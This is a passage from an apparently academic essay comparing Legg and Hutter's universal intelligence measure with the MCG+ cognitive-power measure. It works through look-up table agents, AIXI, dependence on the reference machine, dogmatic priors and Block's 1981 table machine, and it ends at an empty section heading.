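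That reason alone is not enough, because two measures can use different information and still agree. For example, weighing bags of identical coins ranks them in the same order as counting the coins. Supporting the claim requires an agent that scores high on one of Υ and Π and low on the other.

AIXI has the highest possible Υ, and Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no computable policy can equal it. So no computer program can be maximally intelligent in the strict sense, but one could still satisfy a slightly weaker version of the claim that only requires its Υ to be extremely close to the maximum.

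### Building the table agent

A look-up table agent has a stored list of histories with an action next to each. It finds the current history in the list and takes the action it finds there. If the history is missing, it takes a fixed default action. (The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981 as an objection to the Turing test.)

For any margin ε > 0, some finite table has a Υ within ε of the maximum. An elementary argument starts with a near-optimal policy and reduces it to a finite table, lowering Υ by at most ε/4 at each step.

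1. Pick a policy whose Υ is within ε/4 of the maximum. It need not act at random, because a policy that uses chance is in effect a lottery among policies that don't, and at least one of those does as well as their average.
2. Keep finitely many environments. All the weights together add up to at most 1, so if we go through the environments from the heaviest down, the total weight of the rest eventually falls below ε/4. No environment pays out more than 1, so ignoring the rest costs at most ε/4.
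3. Stop after finitely many cycles. In each environment we kept, the policy's expected rewards add up to at most 1, so the amount still to come shrinks towards zero and at some point drops below ε/4. Some environments may take longer than others to reach that point, but there are only finitely many of them, so we can use the longest time for all.
4. Keep finitely many histories. For each environment we kept, some finite set of histories of this length covers all but ε/4 of the probability. The table lists those histories and their beginnings, with the policy's action for each. When a run leaves the table, the agent loses at most 1, and the chance of that is at most ε/4.

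The losses in steps 3 and 4 occur inside each environment. Since the weights add up to at most 1, each step still costs at most ε/4 in the weighted total. Any reward the agent collects by luck after the table runs out can only help. Therefore:

Υ(table agent) ≥ Υ(maximum) − 4 × ε/4 = Υ(maximum) − ε

Legg and Hutter describe each perception (an observation together with its reward) as a symbol from a finite set. There are then only finitely many histories of any given length, and step 4 loses nothing. But some of their examples have infinitely many possible rewards, and the argument works for those too.

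The Two Coins Game with shrinking prizes illustrates how the time limit works. Suppose ε is 0.04, so each step may lose up to 0.01. The prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Those after the seventh round add up to 1/128, which is less than 0.01, so a table for this game can stop after seven rounds. It needs one entry for the first guess, three for the second (one for each number of heads the player might have seen), nine for the third, and so on. A 1,093-entry table is therefore enough for a player who adjusts to biased coins.

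Leike and Hutter published a proof for a version of Υ with discounted rewards and finitely many perceptions. Discounting shortens the proof because the same time limit works in every environment. If two policies agree for the first k cycles, their values differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after cycle k. With a discount factor of 0.95, that share is 0.95^k, which drops below 0.01 after 90 cycles. A table of AIXI's actions for 90 cycles would therefore score within 0.01 of AIXI. Leike and Hutter say this is no surprise, because an agent can do well by memorising what AIXI would do. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the theorem. Legg and Hutter's measure has no discount factor, so the proof for it requires the longer argument above.

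### How large the table would be

If there are 10 possible perceptions in each cycle, a table that covers 50 cycles needs 10 entries for the first cycle, 100 for the second and 10^50 for the last. The total is about 1.1 × 10^50, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. (The entries need to list only the perceptions, because the agent's own past actions follow from the table.)

Without discounting, a table might have to cover far more than the fifty cycles in this example. An environment could give no reward until cycle 10^100 and then reward only an agent that had followed some pattern up to that point. A program can specify 10^100 in a few symbols, so this environment may be simple enough to have a noticeable weight. If ε is small, the table has to cover it.

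Nobody could store such a table. The argument also includes no method for filling it in, since the actions come from a policy close to AIXI, whose actions are not computable. But Υ depends only on the actions an agent takes, so the table's size and the difficulty of building it do not lower its score.

An infinite table listing AIXI's action for every possible history would satisfy the claim literally, because it would have AIXI's policy and therefore exactly the maximum Υ. Like AIXI, it could not run on any computer.

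Coming within ε of the maximum is less impressive if a very simple agent, such as one that always takes the same action, already scores high. How high such an agent scores depends on the weights.

### Scoring the table agent and AIXI with MCG+

Bringsjord and colleagues left out the function needed to calculate Π for either agent, but their three dimensions still allow a rough assessment.

| Dimension | Table agent | AIXI |
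| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional/structural ratio | No structural components | Few or none, depending on the level of description |
| Generality | Memory only, with no links | Memory, learning, prediction and planning, all linked |
| Performance | High if the table covers the tests | High on many tests, but with no guarantee for a particular one |

The table agent consists of a list and a procedure for searching it. Both components are functional, because no serious theory of the mind explains people's choices as the result of looking up their entire past in a list.

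The table agent's success in its environments can't change this verdict. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a machine works as people do because it performs as they do. Its main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers saw this as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. But on one well-known decision task, Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, with no special training for the task and only information about its structure.

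This experiment shows that a good fit does not require Centaur's special training. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the rival systems were also language models and might have worked much as Centaur does. The table agent is a clearer case because its design specifies how it works.

Its generality is harder to score. If the assessor looks for faculties among its components, the agent has at most one, a kind of memory, which has no other faculty to exchange data with. But the assessor could instead look at which kinds of task the agent can do, as Donvito and Lieto did when they applied the original grid to language models. They gave the models full marks for quantitative knowledge because the models could carry out tasks across that domain, even though their performance varied. By that standard, a table that covered enough mathematics, reading and visual puzzles would also get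 full marks in those domains. Bringsjord and colleagues require a faculty to be "meaningfully present" in the agent, which suggests that they would look at the components and give the table a low score.

The performance score depends on whether the assessor wants good results or humanlike ones. If test scores are summed, as in MCG+, perfect answers earn the highest possible total. In Donvito and Lieto's version of the grid, a perfect score on Raven's test earns only 0.79 for accuracy. Their version also includes an error score, which is 1 if a system tends to fail where people fail and 0 if it doesn't. CogSketch, a program for reasoning about drawings that uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, failed on four problems, all among the six hardest for people, so its error score was 1 and its overall performance match was 0.92. A table with no wrong answers cannot fail where people do. If it gets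 an error score of 0 for this reason, its performance match is only about 0.39.

AIXI would probably have a higher Π than the table agent, because it also learns and plans. Some psychologists describe human learning as the revision of probabilities, and an assessor who accepted this theory might count AIXI's way of learning as structural. The likeness disappears at a finer level of detail, because no brain could consider every computable environment and every possible future. AIXI also has no faculty of perception, since its observations arrive as finished symbols. Bringsjord and colleagues similarly think that the whole mathematical science of universal intelligence left perception out.

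The two agents can therefore have almost the same Υ but noticeably different Π. The table agent supports the 2024 claim better than AIXI does, because more of AIXI's parts have some counterpart in a mind.

### Adding or multiplying the scores

Suppose an assessor gives the table agent 0 for structure, 0.1 for generality and 1 for performance, each on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the assessment above for a table that covers all the tests. The average of the three scores is 0.37, and their product is 0.

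Whether the table agent supports the claimed divergence depends on the missing function. If MCG+ takes an average, the agent's Π is modest but not vanishingly small. If MCG+ multiplies, the agent is a very clear example of the divergence.

Donvito and Lieto use a weighted sum, but one of their arguments favours multiplication. They think generality and performance should not make up for the absence of the relevant mechanisms, and they call it paradoxical that, under equal weights, language models could overtake a program based on a theory of metaphor. Their preferred weights only limit such compensation, whereas a product would rule it out. Under those weights, the table agent would get 0.275, nearly all of it from performance.

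Multiplication makes sense if the purpose is to explain human thinking, but it is less convincing for a measure of power. Any agent without structural components would score 0, even if it could solve every problem people can solve and many they can't. We could then infer the divergence from the choice to multiply, without running any tests.

### A test battery is also an environment

If MCG+ adds the scores, the table agent's good test results keep its Π well above zero. An agent would also have to do badly on the tests to get a very small Π, and there is good reason to doubt that an agent with a very high Υ would do badly on them.

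Legg and Hutter observe that an environment can express almost any "game, challenge, problem or test". Raven's Progressive Matrices, for instance, could become a program that shows the agent one problem per cycle and gives a reward of 1/60 for each correct answer. The total reward can't exceed 1, so the program is one of the environments Υ includes. The same is true of every other test in a finite battery, if a computer can present and mark it. It would be odd for an agent to do extremely well across all these environments but fail the tests among them.

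This objection is most convincing for tests of simple patterns. Legg and Hutter discuss the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo designed so that each question has one answer much simpler than the alternatives. One question gives the sequence a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. An agent that prefers simple explanations is well suited to such questions and should need little further experience once it has worked out what earns a reward.

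Many tests also depend on prior learning. A person who sits the Spatial Test Battery already understands the question and knows what a zebra looks like, but Υ measures an agent from its first cycle, before it has any experience. Even AIXI begins without any knowledge of English, so at first it could do little better than guess. It could learn from its rewards if the examiner marked each answer immediately, but examiners usually give the marks at the end. An environment could include years of schooling before the test, and an agent that learns well would probably pass. But then the result would depend on the schooling too, and the published account of MCG+ doesn't specify what training an agent may have before the tests.

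An agent can also fail a particular battery while losing almost none of its Υ. For example, it could behave exactly like AIXI until it sees one of the battery's pictures, then stop answering. Its Υ would fall by at most the combined weight of the environments that might show it that picture, with each weight multiplied by the chance that the picture appears. If no program shorter than 1,000 bits can produce the picture, the loss is roughly 2^−1000, or about 10^−301. Even with a similar exception for every complicated item in the battery, the total loss would be far too small to notice. Exceptions for very simple items, such as the letter sequences in the C-Test, would lower Υ more.

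A look-up table can have the same gaps. Its designer chooses finitely many environments for it to cover, which may or may not include the battery. If the battery's weight is tiny, Υ can be extremely close to the maximum either way. A table agent that fails every test might get 0 for structure, 0.1 for generality and 0 for performance. The average of these scores is 0.03 and their product is 0, so with a suitable battery the 2024 claim holds under both rules.

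The agent that refuses to answer is contrived, but an ordinary agent could fail for a similar reason. Skill with pictures of animals contributes almost nothing to Υ, so a designer who cared only about Υ would have little reason to provide it. The battery-as-environment objection therefore shows that an agent with a high Υ is likely to do well on simple tests, but not on every test a psychologist might choose.

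Even an agent with exactly the maximum Υ may do badly in some environments. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. A designer who knows AIXI's first action can make that action lead to hell. A test that ends at the first wrong answer could have the same effect.

AIXI can also miss rewards because it doesn't explore enough. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of what it does, but in general it does not learn what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. For example, a test might give half a mark for each question the agent skips and a full mark for each correct answer. If AIXI begins with a strong expectation that it will lose all its remaining marks by answering, it will skip every question and never discover its mistake.

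### A high Π with a low Υ

The two measures may also disagree in the opposite direction, if people's Υ is no higher than that of some learning algorithms. Legg and Hutter suspected this might be so, but said it is hard to know without experiments.

Some environments would favour an algorithm over a person. Suppose an environment shows the agent a random symbol in each cycle and rewards it for repeating the symbol it saw 40 cycles ago. A short program can store the last 40 symbols in order and make no mistakes. A person without pencil and paper would soon lose track, even if she understood the rule. But she would recognise many simple patterns that a basic learning algorithm would miss, so this example doesn't establish which of them has the higher Υ.

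A person would presumably have a very high Π under MCG+. Bringsjord and colleagues designed MCG+ for artificial agents, so the fairest comparison is with an artificial agent that accurately reproduces a person's mental mechanisms. Almost all of this agent's components would be structural. It would have the full range of human faculties, with the usual connections between them, and would do as well on psychological tests as the person it copied. If Legg and Hutter's suspicion is right, a learning algorithm with hardly any of these faculties could still have a higher Υ than this agent.

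Existing programs are a less extreme example. Donvito and Lieto, using their preferred weights, give CogSketch 0.57 overall on the original grid and language models an average of 0.32. CogSketch scores higher because it follows a psychological theory of analogy and makes humanlike mistakes on Raven's test, although it cannot process text. Nobody has calculated Υ for either, but a language model connected to a series of simple games could at least try different actions and respond to the results. CogSketch has no general way of doing this, so its Υ would presumably be lower.

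None of these cases brings Υ close to zero, because a person would notice the patterns in very simple environments, which have the most weight. Getting a much lower Υ with the same faculties would require changing what the agent wants. An artificial person who disliked the experiment might understand exactly which actions bring reward and choose the others. Its Π could remain high, because its components and faculties would be unchanged and it might still do its best on psychological tests. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent might have intelligence in an abstract sense without wanting to use it, but they set such cases aside because the intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

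Even this agent could not bring its Υ down to zero. Leike and Hutter note that some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. They add that the lowest possible Υ is as hard to achieve as the highest, because an agent minimizing reward has to predict its environment as well as one maximizing it. A counterpart of AIXI gets the lowest score by making the same calculations and then picking the action with the least expected reward. An artificial person trying to score low would therefore fall short of that minimum for the same reasons that a person trying to score high would fall short of AIXI.

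## How far does the reward score depend on the weighting of environments?

An agent's Υ can depend almost entirely on how well it does in a few very simple environments. This is a second way Υ and Π can disagree, and it doesn't require a look-up table.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. If the most an agent could earn in each was 1, four agents might score as follows:

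| Reward at 3 bits | Reward at 5 bits | Reward at 10 bits | Υ | Share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1572 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15625 | 99.4% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.1560 | 99.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0322 | 20.5% |

The second agent fails completely in the most complex environment but gets 99.4 per cent of the maximum. The third masters that environment but ranks lower because it loses a hundredth of the reward in the simplest one. Hibbard (2009) pointed out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that luck can have the same effect. A less intelligent agent may happen to choose well at the start of a few simple environments and gain a lead that a more intelligent agent may be unable to make up by doing well in very difficult ones.

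An environment's weight falls quickly as its complexity grows. Failing a single environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits lowers the score by at most 2^−1000, which is far too little to notice. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, so a realistic simulation of a school or a hospital would surely be far more complex.

### Do environments of up to 100 bits settle the score?

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its Υ score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

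He is right that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, since only finitely many are at or below it. His claim about the score is less secure, because although each environment above 100 bits has a weight of at most 2^−101, about 4 × 10^−31, there are infinitely many of them, and their combined weight can be much larger.

In a guessing game, the answer key can be any string of binary digits, and the agent earns 1/2 for guessing the first digit correctly, 1/4 for the second, and so on. The game is about as complex as its key. A key of n digits can be described by stating n and then listing the digits, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) shows that this takes at most n + 2 log n bits, plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. For 1,000 digits, stating the length takes about 20 bits, so each key has a weight of at least 2^−1020, leaving the constant aside.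 There are 2^1000 such keys, so their combined weight is at least 2^−20, about one in a million.

Few of these keys have a much shorter description. According to *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), the number of n-digit strings with a complexity below n − k is at most 2^(n−k) times a constant. The keys of every length above k therefore have a total weight of at least roughly 1/k times a constant, which falls far more slowly than 2^−k. An agent that failed in every environment above 1,000 bits could lose much more than 2^−1000.

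Even 1/k is too low an estimate for lengths that a short program can specify. Suppose a program needs only 30 bits to specify that a key of 10^100 digits follows. All keys of that length then have a combined weight of at least 2^−30, about one in a billion, although each is too long to write down. No computable bound that shrinks to zero can stay above the remaining weight, because a short program could use the bound to find a length at which it is close to zero, and the combined weight of the keys of that length would exceed it.

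Whether 100 bits is the right threshold also depends on the machine. If every program had to begin with 100 useless zeros, no environment would have a complexity of 100 bits or less, although the weights would keep the same proportions. Hibbard's weaker statement holds on every machine: for any margin of error, finitely many environments determine the score to within that margin, though their number may be enormous.

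Alexander's claim is more plausible for differences between agents' scores. No agent can predict the digits of a typical key, so all agents earn about half the reward on average in the guessing games, which raises every score by a similar amount. Many other complex environments are simple ones with irrelevant detail added, such as the alternating game preceded by a long random picture. An agent that ignores the picture does as well as it would in the plain game. Simple environments therefore probably settle most comparisons between agents that apply simple patterns wherever they find them, but not necessarily comparisons with an agent whose behavior has endless arbitrary exceptions.

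### Changing the reference machine

The toy sum assumed complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, but these values depend on the reference machine. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem, by which switching machines changes the complexity K by at most a constant.

The choice of universal machine hardly matters when predicting a long sequence. Leike and Hutter recall that when Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of binary digits, its number of errors is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine changes that complexity by at most a constant, so it can add only a constant number of errors.

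For Υ, however, the constant is in an exponent, so adding 7 bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 128. Changing the machine can also shift the complexities of different environments by different amounts. Suppose a second machine gives the three environments complexities of 10, 5 and 3 bits instead of 3, 5 and 10. No complexity has changed by more than 7 bits, but the agent that got 99.4 per cent of the maximum now gets 20.5 per cent, and the agent that failed only in the first environment rises from 20.5 to 99.4 per cent.

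An agent also corrects a bad starting assumption less reliably than a predictor does. An agent such as AIXI may never try the action it is wrong about, whereas a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so it can detect its mistake.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter proved this weakness formally. They used their discounted version of Υ, in which every score lies between 0 and 1, and included environments that may stop responding. The weights form a *prior*, which is how likely an agent such as AIXI considers each environment before it has observed anything.

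To build a dogmatic prior, one picks any computable policy π and defines an environment that behaves like a random draw from all the environments, with their usual weights, until the agent departs from π. After that, the agent is in "hell" and never gets any more reward. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the old weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every environment keeps some weight, so this is still a legitimate universal prior, and some universal machine produces it.

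If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts about 99 per cent confident that disobeying π leads to hell. The punishing environment looks exactly like the ordinary mixture until the agent disobeys, so obeying gives it no evidence against this belief and its confidence stays the same. If it disobeyed, its expected future reward would be at most 0.01/1.01, just under 0.01. It therefore obeys π as long as the expected future reward from doing so is above 0.01.

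One of Leike and Hutter's examples is a task in which the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, an AIXI with the corresponding prior does the same, and guessing at random would do better. In a choice between slot machines, such an AIXI can keep playing any machine that pays something. (An agent that cares only about its very next reward is immune in the prediction task, since hell comes too late to deter it.)

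From this construction Leike and Hutter derive several results about Υ:

- For some machine, an AIXI built on that machine scores within ε of the lowest possible Υ when one measures Υ on the original machine. The prior simply has to make it follow a very bad policy.
- An AIXI built on the original machine can do just as badly if one changes the machine used for the measurement. It is enough to give nearly all the weight to the heaven-or-hell environment that traps AIXI on its first action. AIXI then scores at most ε, while the best agents score at least 1 − ε.
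- For any computable policy, some machine puts its Υ within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter note that this includes the policy "do nothing".

These results are consistent with AIXI having the highest possible Υ when AIXI and Υ use the same machine. But calling an agent "maximally intelligent" by this measure makes no sense without naming the machine, and Bringsjord and colleagues don't name one.

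### An agent that always takes the same action

The clearest case of a high Υ without cognition is an agent that takes the same action forever. Alexander's example of a trivial agent, it "totally ignores the environment". The general theorem covers this agent, but Hibbard's method gives a simpler construction. The construction requires only that the total reward in each environment be at most 1, so it applies to both the original Υ and the discounted version.

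An "up game" pays 1/2 if the agent's first action is up, 1/4 if its second is up, 1/8 if its third is up, and so on. An agent that always goes up collects the full reward of 1. We can define a new machine on which the one-bit program 1 runs the up game, which therefore has a weight of 1/2. If a program begins with eleven zeros, the new machine runs the rest of it on the old machine. All other programs do nothing.

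Every old program is now eleven bits longer, so all the other environments have a total weight of at most 2^−11, about 0.0005. The agent that always goes up has a Υ of at least 0.5, and no agent can exceed about 0.5005. This agent, which takes a single line of code, is therefore within 0.1 per cent of the maximum. Using more zeros brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

The agent's cognitive power would be tiny under any plausible reading of MCG+. It has no structural components, no faculties and, unlike the look-up table agent, no memory. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, it would get about a quarter of the marks by always choosing the same option. If it scores 0, 0 and 0.25 on the three dimensions, the average is 0.08 and the product is 0. The look-up table agent's result depended on how MCG+ combines the dimensions and which tests it includes, but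 these choices make little difference here.

For *every* reference machine, however, some table agent comes close to the maximum Υ, while the constant agent comes close only on a machine that favours its action. On the old machine, the constant agent may do quite badly; for instance, it earns nothing in the alternating game. It therefore shows that an agent with no cognition can get a high Υ if someone chooses the weights for that purpose, but not that this happens on a machine someone would choose for other reasons.

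Alexander proved a related result about any single environment without chance. For every agent that doesn't act at random, there is another that earns the same total reward there while ignoring everything it observes. The second agent replays the actions that the first would take. When one environment has almost all the weight, an agent that responds to its surroundings can therefore get almost the same score as one that doesn't.

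If rewards count only for a limited number of cycles, Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* gives every agent the same Υ. It puts a string of secret bits at the front of every program, one for each cycle, and each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions before passing them on. All strings have equal weight, so whatever the agent does has the effect of a series of fair coin tosses. The constant agent therefore ties with AIXI for the maximum, which satisfies the wording of the 2024 claim exactly. But every agent also ties for the minimum, so the score doesn't distinguish between agents.

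### Restricting the choice of machine

One could reply that nobody would use such machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, and suggest that their results could guide the search for a natural one. The indifference prior is easy to reject because its machine has no short programs. For a lifetime of a million cycles, for example, every program would have to be more than a million bits long to accommodate an arbitrary string of bits.

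It is harder to say what a natural machine is. Leike and Hutter describe a "remarkable but unsuccessful" attempt by Markus Müller in 2010 to define one. He considered a process that moves at random between universal machines, where the probability of each move depends on how short a program one machine needs to simulate the other. If the process had settled into stable proportions, these could have served as a neutral weighting of the machines, but Müller found that no such proportions exist.

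A more modest proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines close to it, meaning that each can run the other's programs with a few extra bits. This rules out machines biased towards something complicated. By Leike and Hutter's figures, specifying a dogmatic machine on the original machine takes roughly as many bits as specifying the policy it favours, ε and the original machine. A machine that is dogmatic about a million-bit policy would therefore probably be ruled out.

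The constant agent, however, has one of the shortest possible policies. In the other direction, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the original's programs when ε is 0.01, and at most 20 when ε is one in a million. A limit low enough to exclude these machines would also exclude nearly all others, because an interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes thousands of bits.

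Limiting the extra bits also does very little to keep scores stable. If the limit is c bits in each direction, every weight, and therefore an agent's score, can change by a factor of up to 2^c. With a limit of 7 bits, an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine might score about 0.004 on another. Someone still has to choose the original machine, as Leike and Hutter observe.

Legg and Veness use a symmetric choice of weights that gives a score of exactly 1/2 to an agent acting at random. One way to achieve this is to give every environment a twin of equal weight in which each reward r becomes 1 − r. If no environment stops early, any agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 1/2, because its rewards in an environment and its twin average 1/2. An agent that learns from its rewards can do better. For example, in the twin of a game that rewards going up, it can notice that going up earns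 nothing and start going down.

Symmetry would thus prevent the constant agent from profiting from a bias towards its favourite action. But suppose most of the weight is on two environments, one where going up first leads to full reward forever and going down first leads to zero reward forever, and a twin where these outcomes are reversed. No agent can tell which one it is in before it acts, so every agent, including the constant one, scores about 1/2, which is again close to the maximum.

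Another possibility is to fix one reference machine by convention. Two laboratories would then agree on what Υ means, although they still couldn't calculate it. The convention would make the ranking of agents definite, but it wouldn't give us a reason to trust that ranking, because a different machine could put two agents in the opposite order. Units of length don't have this problem, since switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer.

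Hibbard suggested a convention of basing the reference machine on an ordinary numerical programming language, with numbers for actions and observations. His reason was that people predict the physical world best with numerical programs, so short programs in such a language should tend to produce environments that resemble the physical world. This is probably the best of these replies, and it would exclude a machine whose shortest program happens to be the up game. It also makes the measure less universal. Hibbard accepted this, writing that our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on the intuitions we develop by using our minds in the physical world.

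The usual defence of the weights 2^−K doesn't settle which machine to use. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) argues that no other "reasonable" prior is essentially better, where a reasonable prior is one that a short program can compute. But the dogmatic prior for the constant agent also meets this definition. The argument concerns prediction, where one can usually ignore constant factors, but Υ is sensitive to them.

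### Does the agent's body affect the score?

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, traces the problem to a mistake he calls computational dualism. Descartes thought of mind and body as separate substances that interact. Bennett argues that AI researchers separate software from hardware in a similar way when they ask how intelligent a program is. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the hardware that interprets it and f₃ the world in which it succeeds or fails, then success depends on f₃(f₂(f₁)), not on the program alone.

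For example, a program may send a robot the command "left" at every junction. If someone crosses the wires to the motors, the same program makes the robot turn right, and its success in a maze may be completely different.

Υ measures policies rather than programs. Legg and Hutter define a policy π as the rule that connects what an agent receives with what it does, so it already includes the effect of the hardware. The robots with normal and crossed wires have different policies, and Υ can give them different scores. Their example is still a good objection to calling a program intelligent regardless of what runs it.

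Bennett presents Leike and Hutter's results as an example of the same problem. The comparison works for AIXI, which uses a reference machine to form its expectations and would act differently with another one. It works less well for Υ, because there the machine sets the weight of each environment, so changing it can alter an agent's score even when the agent's body and behaviour stay the same.

Bodies do affect the weights in another way. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) describes hardware as an "abstraction layer" between software and its surroundings. An environment's complexity depends partly on the form in which it sends observations. Chess takes a fairly short program if the board is sent as 64 symbols, but a much longer one if it is sent as video from a camera above a table. A robot that sees the board through a camera and a computer that receives the symbols therefore play in environments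 with very different weights. Whoever calculates Υ must first decide whether the camera belongs to the agent or to the environment, and the theory has no rule for making that choice.

Bennett's alternative treats mind, body and environment as one system, and favours policies that are no more specific than necessary. He gives equal probability to every task definable in a fixed vocabulary. He thinks this avoids subjective judgements about form, but a different vocabulary would define a different set of tasks, so choosing a vocabulary raises much the same difficulty as choosing a reference machine.

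### Can a measure do without these weights?

Counting all environments equally would be simpler, but it is impossible when there are infinitely many. Hibbard examined a finite version. Each environment has a finite number of states, and a rule gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each state and action. The environment can never return to an earlier state. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, and rewards at each time count equally across them, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, the best learner and the constant agent both get 1/2.

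This is because every possible reward follows any given history equally often across the whole set of environments, so an agent can learn nothing about the future from the past. Hibbard (2011) proved this in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. The proof is related to the "No Free Lunch" theorems about optimisation methods. He considered its conditions realistic because the physical universe holds a finite amount of information and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from returning exactly to an earlier state.

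A measure of learning therefore has to favour environments in which learning is possible. Hibbard saw this as the purpose of weighting by program length, since agents can more easily learn the behaviour of an environment that a short program generates. But he also questioned this use of Occam's razor, because the razor favours shorter answers, whereas the programs in Υ are the questions. He argued that longer programs tend to be harder questions and so arguably deserve more weight. His reviewers discouraged him from including this point. The weights on an infinite list of environments have to shrink, but a finite test could give longer programs more weight.

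Every comparison that Υ makes between agents comes from the weights. Without weights, one agent could be counted as better than another if it did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. No agent beats AIXI by this test, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats any other policy either. If two policies choose different actions after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history, then gives full reward forever after the first policy's choice and none after the second's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither policy does at least as well as the other in every environment.

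This makes the objection by Dominitz and Manski more serious. They describe decision-making under uncertainty in two steps. The decision-maker first discards any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, then chooses among the rest. There is broad agreement about the first step, but reasonable people disagree about the second. In the class of all computable environments, the first step discards no policies, so the choice among them depends entirely on the second. Υ makes that choice by giving simpler environments more weight.

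Dominitz and Manski think the word "simplicity" is too vague for this purpose, since people interpret it very differently. They also doubt that the world is simple in any useful sense, because simple and complex things exist together in nature, as when elementary particles combine to form molecules, planets and galaxies. This example is weak, because a short program can in principle produce a galaxy from simple laws. The objection about vagueness is stronger, because Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise only after someone has chosen a machine, and people who disagree about what is simple can choose different machines.

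Some well-known decision rules need no weights, but they can't rank the agents. One rule judges an agent by its worst result, which is 0 for every agent because some environment never gives any reward. Another looks at an agent's largest *regret*, the difference between the reward it received and what the best policy for that environment would have received. Some environments give a reward of 1 only if the agent's first n actions match a particular sequence. For any agent, there is at least one such sequence that it produces with probability at most 1/2^n. As n grows, the agent's regret in the corresponding environment approaches 1, so the largest regret is the same for every agent.

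A more promising approach is to use several sets of weights and report only the comparisons that come out the same under all of them. Dominitz and Manski recommend something similar for science in general, objecting to picking one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. In the toy example, an agent that succeeds in the first two environments scores higher on both machines than one that succeeds only in the first. An agent that fails only in the first environment scores higher than one that fails only in the third on one machine but lower on the other, so one would report no ranking between them. The set of machines still has to be limited. If it included every universal machine, the constant agent would score close to the maximum on some of them, and no agent could safely be ranked above it.

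## Does earning reward in many environments require cognitive abilities?

Earning reward in many environments does not in principle require cognitive abilities, because an agent that follows a stored list of actions earns as much reward as one that works out the same actions by thinking. But the list becomes too long to store when an environment can develop in many different ways. An agent that does well in complicated environments must therefore store its information more compactly. Nobody has shown that such an agent also needs the abilities that MCG+ assesses, or that a high Υ requires doing well in complicated environments.

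### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked the view that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. He first tried to improve that view. The Turing test relies on a human judge, and judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. It did little more than pick out key words, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block's improved version therefore drops the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Someone who is paralysed or a clever person who plays dumb still has this capacity.

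Block then described a machine that has the capacity but, in his view, no intelligence. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After each further remark from the judge, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far and types the next sentence of a matching string. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers.

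The argument also covers robots. If a robot's sensors pass on a finite number of different signals, as a digital camera does, only finitely many sequences of signals can occur in a given time. The programmers could prepare a response to each sequence.

One objection is that every machine owes its intelligence to its makers. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would work out its own answers. By contrast, if his list machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it for that very conversation.

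This reply depends on how the list came about. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, a paper from 2014, proposes a rule that the table must not come from sentient beings enacting responses to all the possible inputs. If a random process happened to produce the same table, there would be no programmer to credit. Block would then need his other reason, that the machine's information processing lacks the necessary "richness". He suggested that this richness might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted that he could not define it.

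Block also compared his machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays as well as they do without understanding the game. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Jones would lose if he had to play one grandmaster alone, and Υ includes environments in which he would have to. His lack of skill would therefore show in his behaviour, whereas Block's machine can respond without anyone else present.

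Block's argument also only partly supports MCG+, because it rules out one kind of mechanism without requiring a human one. He imagined Martians who behave like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. The functional/structural ratio in MCG+ would count against the Martians for every component that works differently from ours.

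### What Legg and Hutter don't care about

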